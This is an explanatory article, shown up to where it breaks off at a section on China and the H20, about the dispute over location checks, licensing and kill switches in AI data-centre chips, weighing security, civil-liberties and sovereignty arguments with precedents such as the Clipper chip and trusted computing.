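# The dispute over kill switches and on-chip governance of AI chips

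## What is being proposed for AI chips, and who disagrees about it

On-chip governance mechanisms are features in an AI chip's hardware or firmware that report or restrict how the chip is used, to help enforce rules set by a government, a treaty or the vendor. Some researchers call them hardware-enabled mechanisms. The proposals concern the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US designer Nvidia. Most do not cover gaming cards or phone chips. Supporters want to use the mechanisms first to enforce US export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and perhaps later to verify international agreements on AI. Opponents, including chipmakers, security specialists and civil-liberties advocates, see the mechanisms as deliberate weaknesses in machines that other people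 own.

### Why chips attract controls

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their case for such mechanisms on the fact that a chip is a physical object a seller can withhold, while data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for those chips need not affect much else.

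There are also few makers. Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print circuits. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors above 90% as of 2023. A government that can persuade a handful of companies in allied countries can therefore change nearly every advanced AI chip. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this concentration is loosening over roughly the time the harder mechanisms would need, which is 18 months to 4 years of development and then about 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

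There was considerable evidence by 2025 that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was none. Fortune described the company's flagship products that year as multimillion-dollar systems with up to 72 GPUs. One of them weighs nearly two tons, which Huang gave as a reason to doubt that anyone smuggled them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* collected some of the evidence, including a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, and a fraud case against three men in Singapore. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them on, and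 the shell company vanishes. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

Huang conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman's account of the closed session reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. That leaves the scale of the smuggling in dispute. In October, Nvidia had called the diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

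### The basic concepts

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. A phone's firmware runs before the operating system loads, so changing it can alter everything that runs afterward. Vendors normally sign firmware updates with a secret number, called a signing key, so that the chip will accept them. Similarly, an iPhone rejects applications that lack a valid signature, but anyone who stole the right key could make the phone accept a forged one.

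The part that checks signatures also needs protection, and the chain of checks has to end somewhere. It ends at the root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks everything else and is trusted without being checked itself. In the iPhone, this is code that Apple permanently builds into the processor at manufacture.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives two everyday examples. Google uses such features to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

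The value of any of these proposals depends on the threat model, which specifies the attackers a design is meant to resist and their access and resources. An anti-cheating check has to stop a player at home, while an export-control lock may have to withstand a state laboratory that has the chip on a bench and can destroy a few hundred others while learning how it works. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware, and it treats minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings as separate engineering problems.

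Finally, every control fails at some point, and its designers must choose what happens then. In a power cut, a vault door stays locked (it fails closed) and a fire exit unlocks (it fails open). The security module that CNAS sketches fails closed, since it blocks a chip that lacks valid firmware or, where one applies, a current licence. When a location check simply goes unanswered, it fails open and the chip keeps running. If a control fails closed, an outage in the licensing system can block an honest owner's chips. Failing open avoids this, but it also lets a smuggler evade the control by breaking the check.

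### A scale of outside power

Ansari counts 20 hardware-level mechanisms in the literature and sorts them by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ranking them by how much power each gives to someone other than the chip's operator is more useful for understanding the dispute over kill switches.

Location verification is the most limited proposal. In the best-known design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method can rule out that a chip sold to Malaysia is somewhere much farther away, but it does not give an address. Nvidia already has a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers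 to monitor their own chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers collects read-only data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, with cryptographic attestation on the two newest chip generations.

Some proposals would limit computing capacity. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links between chips that could cap how many of them work together. Companies typically train the most advanced models on very large clusters, sometimes more than 100,000 chips, so a chip that can join only a small group would lose most of its value for that training but stay useful for ordinary work. Other proposals would count a chip's operations and halt it at a threshold. Ansari judges that such metering still needs research and has no working prototype. Adjustability matters because a limit that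 the vendor can raise or lower is close to a licence, whereas one fixed permanently at the factory gives nobody any power afterwards.

Under licensing, a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds an unexpired signed licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. In the offline version, the owner can deliver the licence without connecting the chip to a network. If the issuer declines to renew the licence, the chip stops or slows when the old one runs out, without the issuer sending a command to stop.

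Remote disablement gives the most control because someone can send a command to make the chip stop working whenever they choose. If the effect is permanent, engineers call it bricking.

| Mechanism | What the outsider gains | If the outsider does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Rough knowledge of where the chip is | The chip runs |
| Capacity limit | A ceiling on cluster size or computation | The ceiling stays where it was |
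| Licensing | The choice whether to renew | The chip stops or slows at expiry |
| Remote disablement | The power to stop the chip at will | The chip runs |

The two strongest mechanisms worry different people because they fail in different ways, as the last column shows. If a licensing body goes bankrupt, loses its keys or falls out with a customer's government, chips stop working because it no longer issues licences. A disablement system is harmless while idle, but does damage if the wrong person gains control of the channel used to disable chips.

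In public debate, people call all of these mechanisms "kill switches". In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent them from booting without a proper export licence. This combines location verification with licensing, but PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* reported it as a plan for remote disablement and bricking, and Zuhair's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* called it a kill switch. Researchers are not much more precise. Ansari's survey includes a design called "embedded off-switches" that consists of thousands of small licence checks. O'Gara and colleagues, explaining the benefits of location reports, go from one end of the scale to the other in a single sentence, from knowing where chips have gone to deactivating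 them there.

From here on, "kill switch" means only a feature that lets someone other than the operator disable a chip by sending it a command. The term does not cover licensing, although the distinction may not matter to an owner whose licence has lapsed.

### The argument so far

- **January 2024:** RAND, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, and CNAS, in its report on governable chips, set out how features on the chip could help to enforce export controls.
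- **May 2025:** Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips, and Foster joined a bipartisan group behind a House version.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia declared that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should.
- **December 2026:** Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to publish in final form and pass.

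The current bill would let officials learn where chips are but would not let them turn the chips off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes. It does not require a feature in the chip, since facility inspections or sworn statements from companies could also satisfy it. Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect.

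### The parties and what they want

Chipmakers want to sell abroad, and foreign buyers have a reason to go elsewhere if they suspect that the US government can track or disable a chip. CSIS judged in 2025 that Nvidia, AMD and Intel worried more about this than about the engineering cost. In China alone, Eastland puts Nvidia's sales of less-advanced chips at $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. Trade associations lobby for the same interest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to oppose "burdensome" tracking requirements and ask for a technical feasibility review first.

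Cybersecurity policy groups, some of which draw members or money from the technology industry, object to the precedent a government would set by requiring a security-sensitive feature in a product. Civil-liberties groups worry more about who would be watching and whom the mechanism might silence. The Clipper chip of the 1990s is the obvious precedent for both concerns. The US National Security Agency backed the device, which would have given the government access to encryption keys in consumer products. O'Gara and colleagues, who support on-chip mechanisms, acknowledge that governments could use badly designed ones to infringe privacy and suppress legitimate activity.

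AI governance researchers at places such as RAND, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy want enforceable rules on powerful AI. Many of them also want the chip features in place before anyone has decided what to use them for, because hardware takes years to change. They also have backers. Transformer, which published an article fairly sympathetic to location checks, disclosed that its publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and employs one of the experts quoted in the article.

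Academic hardware researchers do not share a single position. Specialists from six universities co-wrote the O'Gara paper with authors from RAND, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and it covers open problems at least as much as uses. Ansari, a computer engineer, complains that policy writers invoke "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them or which attacker they are meant to resist. If governments follow CNAS's advice to fund tamper-proofing research and pay prizes for finding vulnerabilities, some of that money will go to university laboratories.

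The US government has conflicting aims, to tighten controls on AI chips and to sell them to China. Congress has moved towards tighter controls with bipartisan support, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification. Yet *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Business Times adds that the US government was to take 25% of the revenue. China's government wants dependable hardware now and a domestic industry later, and a scare about American chips helps that industry. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled.

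Much of the public criticism comes from bodies with a commercial stake, which is a good reason to check their claims but does not settle whether they are right. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could of course do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). This is thin evidence, because Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

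Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence of whether tracking is feasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's testimony, the company said it would require cloud providers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence against smuggling. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This makes it hard to argue that tracking cooperative customers is infeasible. It is less clear whether tracking works on a smuggler who controls the server, and Nvidia has not said how its audits will verify location. The security objection does not depend on feasibility, since a feature that is easy to build can still be dangerous.

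## The security case against mandated controls

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the security objection to on-chip controls in the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. HotHardware, in *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, interpreted the post as a response to both China's questions about the H20 and the push in the US Congress to track exported chips.

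The post mostly states its position without arguing for it. The reasoning is clearer in an analysis of the Chip Security Act by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group with ties to the technology industry, and in older work on government access to encrypted data. The argument is that a control the operator cannot override is a privileged function, and privileged functions have bugs. Bugs in hardware are hard to patch, and sometimes impossible. Because hospitals, government agencies and industry use the same chips, they would all share any flaw in the control.

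### From a privileged function to a shared flaw

A function is privileged if it can do things that the operator's own software cannot do or undo. Any mechanism meant to bind the operator must be privileged, because otherwise a smuggler would turn it off. Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that advocates instead point to iPhones, which can also give their location and which their owners can disable remotely after a theft. Reber replies that the phone's owner chooses to use those features.

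The premise is true by definition for licensing and kill switches, but for location checks it depends on the design. Reber approves of monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began that way. But for the foreign cloud providers that now have to use it, the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Customers who must accept the software to buy the chips have not quite given the kind of consent Reber meant.

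Few people dispute the second premise, that privileged functions have bugs. To enforce an offline licence, a chip must read an external file, check its signature, keep a trustworthy count of time or use, and stop at the right moment. A programmer can make a mistake in any of these steps, and the code runs at a level where the operating system cannot contain the damage. The two sides disagree about how much risk a control adds to a chip that already checks signed firmware and performs attestation. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that the encryption key needed for location checks is already in Nvidia's processors. If he is right, a location check would need much less new machinery than a licensing system. The long record of Intel's Management Engine, a privileged subsystem in ordinary PCs, shows how such additions fare.

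Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is accurate for circuits and start-up code fixed in the chip at the factory, which usually include the root of trust, but less accurate for firmware, which the vendor can update. His own example of how the industry ought to treat vulnerabilities is the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors. Vendors could not rewire the processors they had already sold, but they reduced the danger considerably with software and firmware updates.

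Updates do not reach every chip, however. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that if the rules or the mechanism change later, older chips could keep the old vulnerabilities, and that security teams already struggle with products their makers no longer support. Designers could fix the control in silicon, but then its bugs would be permanent. Making it updatable would let anyone who steals the vendor's signing key change it too. Nvidia already runs that risk with its firmware, but a key that also controls whether chips may run would be worth more to a thief.

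The fourth premise concerns where the chips are used. Reber lists CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles. Much of this list is irrelevant because the current proposals concern advanced data-centre chips, which game consoles, for example, do not contain. The Center argues more convincingly that manufacturers sell the same advanced chips in the US and allied countries, so a mechanism added to catch smugglers would also be in machines that serve the American government, its military and critical infrastructure. Manufacturers could avoid this by putting the mechanism only in an export version. Nvidia has made separate models before, including the H20 for China, but a second version costs money, and foreign customers would know that theirs contained the control.

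A flaw in the control would therefore exist in all of these places at once. A hospital or data centre can prepare for ordinary hardware faults by keeping spares, because such faults usually affect one machine at a time. Spares of the same design do not help against an attacker who has found a flaw in it. The Center warns that lives could be at risk if chips in medical or safety systems shut down and nothing takes over. How many chips one compromise could disable depends on how a design divides its keys and channels.

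The same reasoning applies to a bug in any Nvidia driver, and nobody proposes to do without drivers. But customers want the driver, and cautious customers can restrict or replace much of the optional software around it. A mandated control does nothing for the customer's own work, and the customer cannot remove it. This is the best reason to hold mandated controls to a higher standard than ordinary features, even if the added risk is small.

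### Who makes the argument

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Our Impact* describes the Center as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit founded in 2017 within the cybersecurity services group of the law firm Venable. Section 501(c)(6) is the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. Ari Schwartz, who coordinates the Center, is also Venable's managing director of cybersecurity services, and the Center's *Board Members* page includes a policy executive from Cisco. The Center also runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition. The Coalition for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Leading Cybersecurity Technology Providers Launch Coalition To Address Critical Policy Issues* (2016) lists the founding members of a related group as Arbor Networks, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle, Rapid7 and Symantec.

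That list, from 2016, does not include Nvidia, but it does include Intel, which designs AI chips, and Microsoft and Oracle, which rent them out. It does not show who funds the Center now. The Center has long opposed encryption backdoors, including in comments on Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, so it did not invent its position to suit chipmakers.

Its analysis overreaches in places. The Senate bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The Center concludes from this that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, which treats a feasibility study as a requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. It quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such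 as a kill switch.

Trade associations make a softer objection. The Information Technology Industry Council, in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, grants that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but worries that a government mandate would raise questions about the security of American technology and push customers elsewhere. Buyers could lose trust in the chips and leave even if the mechanism were perfectly safe.

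It is hard to find an independent hardware-security researcher who has argued, under their own name, that controls on AI chips would make computing less safe, so the case against these controls relies heavily on expert work about other subjects. The academics who worked with O'Gara and colleagues treat the unsolved security problems as a research agenda, not as grounds for giving up. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that some security specialists are more optimistic still and think engineers can build location verification without compromising the chip or customers' confidentiality. The article does not name them, however, and unnamed experts are weak evidence for either side.

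### What carries over from the encryption debate

That work is mostly about exceptional access, a built-in way for police or intelligence agencies to read encrypted data. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard case against it. Its fifteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. The paper names three general problems, which apply to AI chips to very different degrees.

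The first is that exceptional access would reverse good practice. Well-designed messaging systems delete each decryption key straight after use, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Police access would require someone to keep the keys. This objection does not apply to a chip that only reports its location or checks a licence, because neither task involves keeping a copy of anyone's data.

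The second problem is complexity. Every new feature can interact with existing ones and create vulnerabilities, and Abelson and colleagues feared that hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build and test access features. AI chips come from a handful of companies, which makes them more like telephone networks. According to Abelson and colleagues, telephone operators tend to use similar technologies and are more likely to have the resources to manage such flaws. The group also notes that access features are hard to test because they are used in secret. This objection applies to chip controls only if a government chooses secrecy, since it could instead publish the design and invite researchers to attack it.

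The third problem, concentrated targets, carries over best. Someone has to hold the credentials that unlock the data, and an attacker who steals them can unlock it too. Security engineers would normally keep such keys offline or split them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues argue that this is impractical when police want access quickly. They cite the attacks on the US Office of Personnel Management, in which many federal agencies lost sensitive data because they depended on the office's insecure systems.

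How vulnerable a chip control is to key theft depends on how fast it has to work. A kill switch intended for emergencies is fully exposed, because someone must be able to use its key at short notice. An authority that renews licences every few months could keep its key in a vault and require several people to be present when it signs. A location check needs no key that can stop a chip. Stealing its secrets would let someone fake a location or learn where chips are, which is harmful but much less serious than being able to stop them.

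Abelson and colleagues also ask anyone who proposes regulation to first present concrete technical requirements for others to examine, and they advise legislators to reject proposals without them. This seems a fair test for Foster's planned licensing bill. A rule that chips must verify a licence before they connect specifies almost nothing about who holds the key, how the chip keeps time or what happens in an outage. These details largely determine how dangerous the control would be.

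### What Blaze found in the Clipper chip

Reber and the Center both cite the Clipper chip as historical proof. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. The government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and the Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993.

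Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key in case the authorities need it. As Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes it, the system worked as follows:

1. Two devices agreed on a session key, an 80-bit secret for that conversation.
2. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key, which the manufacturer had assigned to it. Two federal agencies were to hold the unit keys jointly, so that neither could supply one alone.
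3. The chip combined the encrypted session key with its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. It encrypted this 128-bit package with a family key common to all the chips. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
4. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF with a valid checksum.
5. Agents who intercepted the call could open the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. With authorisation, they then got half of the unit key from each agency, combined the halves, and recovered the session key and the conversation.

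The weakness was in the fourth step. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test the checksum but not whether the LEAF contained the real session key. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had a prototype card from the NSA that contained a version of the chip. He programmed a computer to send random strings to the card until it accepted one as a valid LEAF. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so the search would take 42 minutes on average, or less than 45 seconds with 60 cards. That was too slow for a phone call but practical for stored files or email. The other party's chip would accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message normally, but an agent who opened the LEAF would find only random bits. If two people both wanted to avoid escrow, the receiver could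 more easily generate a LEAF on the spot and feed it to their own chip, so the sender never had to transmit one.

Blaze's methods worked against the wiretapper. He says that none of them lets an attacker read encrypted traffic, and that in a sense they make users safer by removing the LEAF as a target. The government used the same point in its defence. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the techniques defeated only the law-enforcement feature and left users' privacy intact.

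Critics of AI-chip controls often cite the episode for the opposite lesson. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which is wrong. Reber writes, more vaguely, that flaws in the system could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software. Blaze did expect people to share software patches that defeated escrow, but users would install those patches themselves. Applied to AI chips, his result is a precedent for a smuggler getting around a licence check, not for a foreign hacker shutting down a hospital's computers. It supports the critics' other claim, that controls would fail against a determined owner.

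Blaze considered whether a chip could protect the LEAF by accepting only a limited number of wrong LEAFs, perhaps destroying itself once it reached the limit. He thought this would be difficult to engineer reliably, and it would also let an adversary disable someone else's device by injecting noise into the line. His warning bears directly on kill switches because chip controls that fail closed face the same trade-off. If a chip stops whenever it detects possible tampering, outsiders have a reason to fake the signs of tampering.

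Blaze (2011) also says in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that Clipper did endanger its users, because the government would have had to protect a growing database of their keys, a very attractive target for unauthorised eavesdroppers. Nobody found out how well the government would have protected it, because only AT&T brought a full product to market. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound LEAF, partly because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. Clipper's commercial failure is therefore poor evidence about its security.

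### Intruders in surveillance systems

Telephone surveillance provides better evidence that outsiders can exploit a government's access. The US requires regulated telecommunications companies to build in some capacity for court-ordered interception. According to Abelson and colleagues, state actors and others had exploited weaknesses related to these requirements in "a small but troubling number of cases" by 2015. They also report that Chinese agents hacked Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the US was watching.

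In a much larger case, which became public in 2024, a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into several American telecommunications companies. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed the break-ins in a joint statement that November (FBI and CISA 2024). According to the passage TechTarget quotes, the hackers obtained customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and certain information that was subject to court-ordered law-enforcement requests. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the third item more broadly, as the systems that companies use to let agencies track people's communications.

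This supports the critics' claim that attackers seek out access systems and sometimes reach them. It does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap function. A senior FBI official said the hackers had much broader aims and that intercept systems were one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). They might have breached the same networks without a law requiring wiretap capacity, though they would have found less to steal.

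In February 2026 the FBI detected an intrusion into one of its systems. According to an unnamed source cited in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026), the system managed wiretaps and foreign-intelligence surveillance warrants. By April the bureau had classed the intrusion as a "major incident" and informed Congress. The system held personal data on people under investigation and records of whom surveillance targets had contacted, but not what they said (Thomas, 2026, *FBI Warns Congress*). The intruders got in through an outside vendor, and several news outlets named China as the suspect.

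The FBI breach may be the most instructive of these cases for AI chips, because the weak point was an organisation that used the access, or one of its suppliers, and the breach didn't require a flaw in anyone's telephone. A licensing authority would have suppliers too. A chip that checked signatures flawlessly could still accept licences or commands signed by a thief who had broken into the authority's systems.

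In all these cases, however, the intruders were after information. Spies usually want to go unnoticed for as long as possible, while someone who disables thousands of chips is noticed at once. The cases are good evidence that capable states break into such systems, but little evidence of how often a state would use a power to disable chips. That probably depends on whether the state is already in a serious conflict with the US.

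### Reading data and stopping a chip

Supporters of location checks reply that access to a chip's data is different from control over whether it runs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check would provide neither, whereas Clipper existed to let the government read private communications. The feature could be added through a software update and use the authenticated channels that Nvidia's remote attestation services already use. Companies would receive the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

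This reply to the Clipper comparison is mostly right. An attacker who took over a location check that worked as intended would learn roughly where some chips are, which matters for a military site but reveals far less than its files would. The reply is weaker on bugs, because it describes what the software is supposed to do. A flaw can give an attacker powers the designer never intended, and how many depends on where the code runs. A read-only program on the customer's server offers little to exploit, but new code in the chip's firmware could offer much more.

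The reply also does not justify licensing or kill switches. The distinction applies to them, since neither needs to read any data, but it only changes the kind of harm. If an attacker can stop the machines that process a hospital's scans, patients suffer even though their records remain confidential. Security engineers generally count loss of availability as a failure, just as they do loss of secrecy.

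Part of the argument is about the word "backdoor", which neither side uses consistently. The Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, which would exclude any control that a public law requires. Yet it calls Clipper a backdoor, even though the government openly announced Clipper's escrow feature. Reber writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, although the bills before Congress do not propose a secret one. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* calls it debatable whether Nvidia's own location software would count as a backdoor.

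The same dispute arose in the older debate over encryption. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders. Abelson and colleagues still objected, because complexity and the custody of keys create risks whether or not the public knows about the access. These objections also apply to a publicly announced licensing system.

The Fund's most reassuring claim is that the chip's owner would control the location software. That control removes much of the security worry, because the owner can inspect the software, restrict it and switch it off if someone finds a flaw, but it also lets a smuggler who owns the chip do the same.

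## The civil-liberties and sovereignty case: abuse by whoever holds the key

Even if a control had no bugs and nobody ever stole its keys, the authority that issues licences or sends shutdown commands could misuse its power, lawfully or unlawfully. Civil-liberties advocates worry about what the authority might do to people and companies under its own jurisdiction, while foreign governments worry that it might act against them.

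The most obvious abuse would be for a government to shut off the chips of a company that has fallen out with it, a researcher whose work embarrasses it, or a whole country. Export controls already let the US government block sales of new chips, but not disable chips that customers have installed. A kill switch or a licensing system would make that possible. Licensing abuse would be harder to detect, because an official who wants to punish a company could leave its renewal application in a queue, and the company would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

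The ability to disable chips might give Washington leverage over an ally even if it never uses it. If a country's banks and ministries run on chips that Washington can stop, its government has to consider that risk in every trade dispute. Assurances from the present administration offer only limited protection, because the chips may still be running under the next one.

How much a controller could learn about a customer's work depends on the design. A timed location check reveals nothing about that work, but enforcing a rule about what a chip may compute requires monitoring the computation. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can see everything that passes between them. They want it to release only narrow statements, such as that training a model took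 less than a certain amount of computation. But anyone who can change the processor's rules could make it disclose more.

Critics also expect a control to be used for more purposes once it exists. More than twenty years ago, during a dispute over ordinary PCs, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described how this might happen.

### The trusted-computing debate

In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD promoted a PC standard they called trusted computing. A small monitoring chip recorded a fingerprint of the machine's hardware and software at start-up. If the fingerprint matched an approved configuration, the chip released the keys to protected files. It could also certify the configuration to outsiders, a process called attestation, so that a film studio, for example, could check a consumer's PC before deciding whether to send it a film.

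Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, objected that whoever controlled the trusted-computing infrastructure would gain enormous power, as if everyone had to use the same bank or lawyer. He expected censorship to expand in steps, without anyone having to build anything new after the first. A police force would get an order against a pornographic picture of a child, and every compliant PC would delete it. Then someone suing for libel would get an order against a document. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had ever written on the system.

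Users could switch the feature off, but they would lose access to their protected files and perhaps their bank accounts, so Anderson thought this freedom would be worth little. The owner of an AI chip would be in a similar position if the chip slowed down or stopped without a licence.

Anderson's forecasts were too gloomy. He suggested that switching trusted computing off might have intolerable consequences by 2008. Security chips became standard in PCs, but the general system of remote deletion he feared did not follow. Much of his argument also concerns documents, and licensing an AI chip would not require inspecting them.

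Anderson's point about states carries over to AI chips much better. At a symposium in Berlin, he imagined a US president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler asked about the button for Europe's PCs. Anderson conceded that he was exaggerating, but only slightly.

He also passed on a more charitable view from Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham said some applications have to constrain the user, for example to stop people tampering with a car's odometer before they sell it. Supporters of chip controls could make the same argument about preventing smuggling. The comparison fits a chip that reports its location better than one that needs a licence to run, since an odometer records distance but cannot stop the car.

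### Owner override and why it defeats governance

Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, made a narrower complaint. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) accepted that new hardware could improve security, for example by isolating programs from one another and storing keys safely. He objected that attestation did not distinguish between protecting a computer's owner and protecting the computer *against* its owner. Some banks at the time accepted only Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by setting another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the machine would sign only a true description of its software, so this workaround would fail.

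Schoen's remedy was "owner override", which lets an owner who is physically present at the machine make it sign a description of her choice instead of the true one. A virus cannot do this, so attestation still exposes changes made without the owner's knowledge. Outsiders can no longer detect changes she makes deliberately.

An override is a problem for AI chips because the owner may be the smuggler. It would let him certify that a chip runs approved firmware when it does not, or that it performed a tenth of the computation it did. Schoen's version changes only what a machine reports, so a chip that checks its own licence would still stop when the licence expired. But Schoen wanted the owner's will always to prevail over that of outsiders, and applying this principle to licensing would let the owner run the chip without a licence. A timed location check would still partly work, because the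 override cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive sooner. However, an owner who could also copy the chip's key to a computer near the server could fake the reply.

Owner override and binding controls are therefore incompatible by design. Schoen acknowledged that his proposal had drawbacks even for PCs, though in 2003 he thought it was worth them. It would not stop cheating in online games, and nobody could send data to an untrusted person's computer and still control what that person did with it.

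An owner override would do more harm in a data centre. Petrie and colleagues point out that demand for better protection of models and data has already produced confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption to shield a customer's work. A company that rents such a machine relies on attestation to know that the owner has not tampered with it. An override would remove that assurance, so some customers have good reason to want hardware that its owner cannot override.

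Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea. A discussion published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2003) considered keeping attestation truthful and regulating its misuse. Its author was undecided, but suspected that lawyers would prefer regulation and technologists the override. The author also warned that a company could easily hide an anti-competitive motive behind a security justification. A government could use security as a pretext at least as easily, and a foreign buyer might have to challenge the decision in the courts of the country that had cut it off.

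### China and the H20

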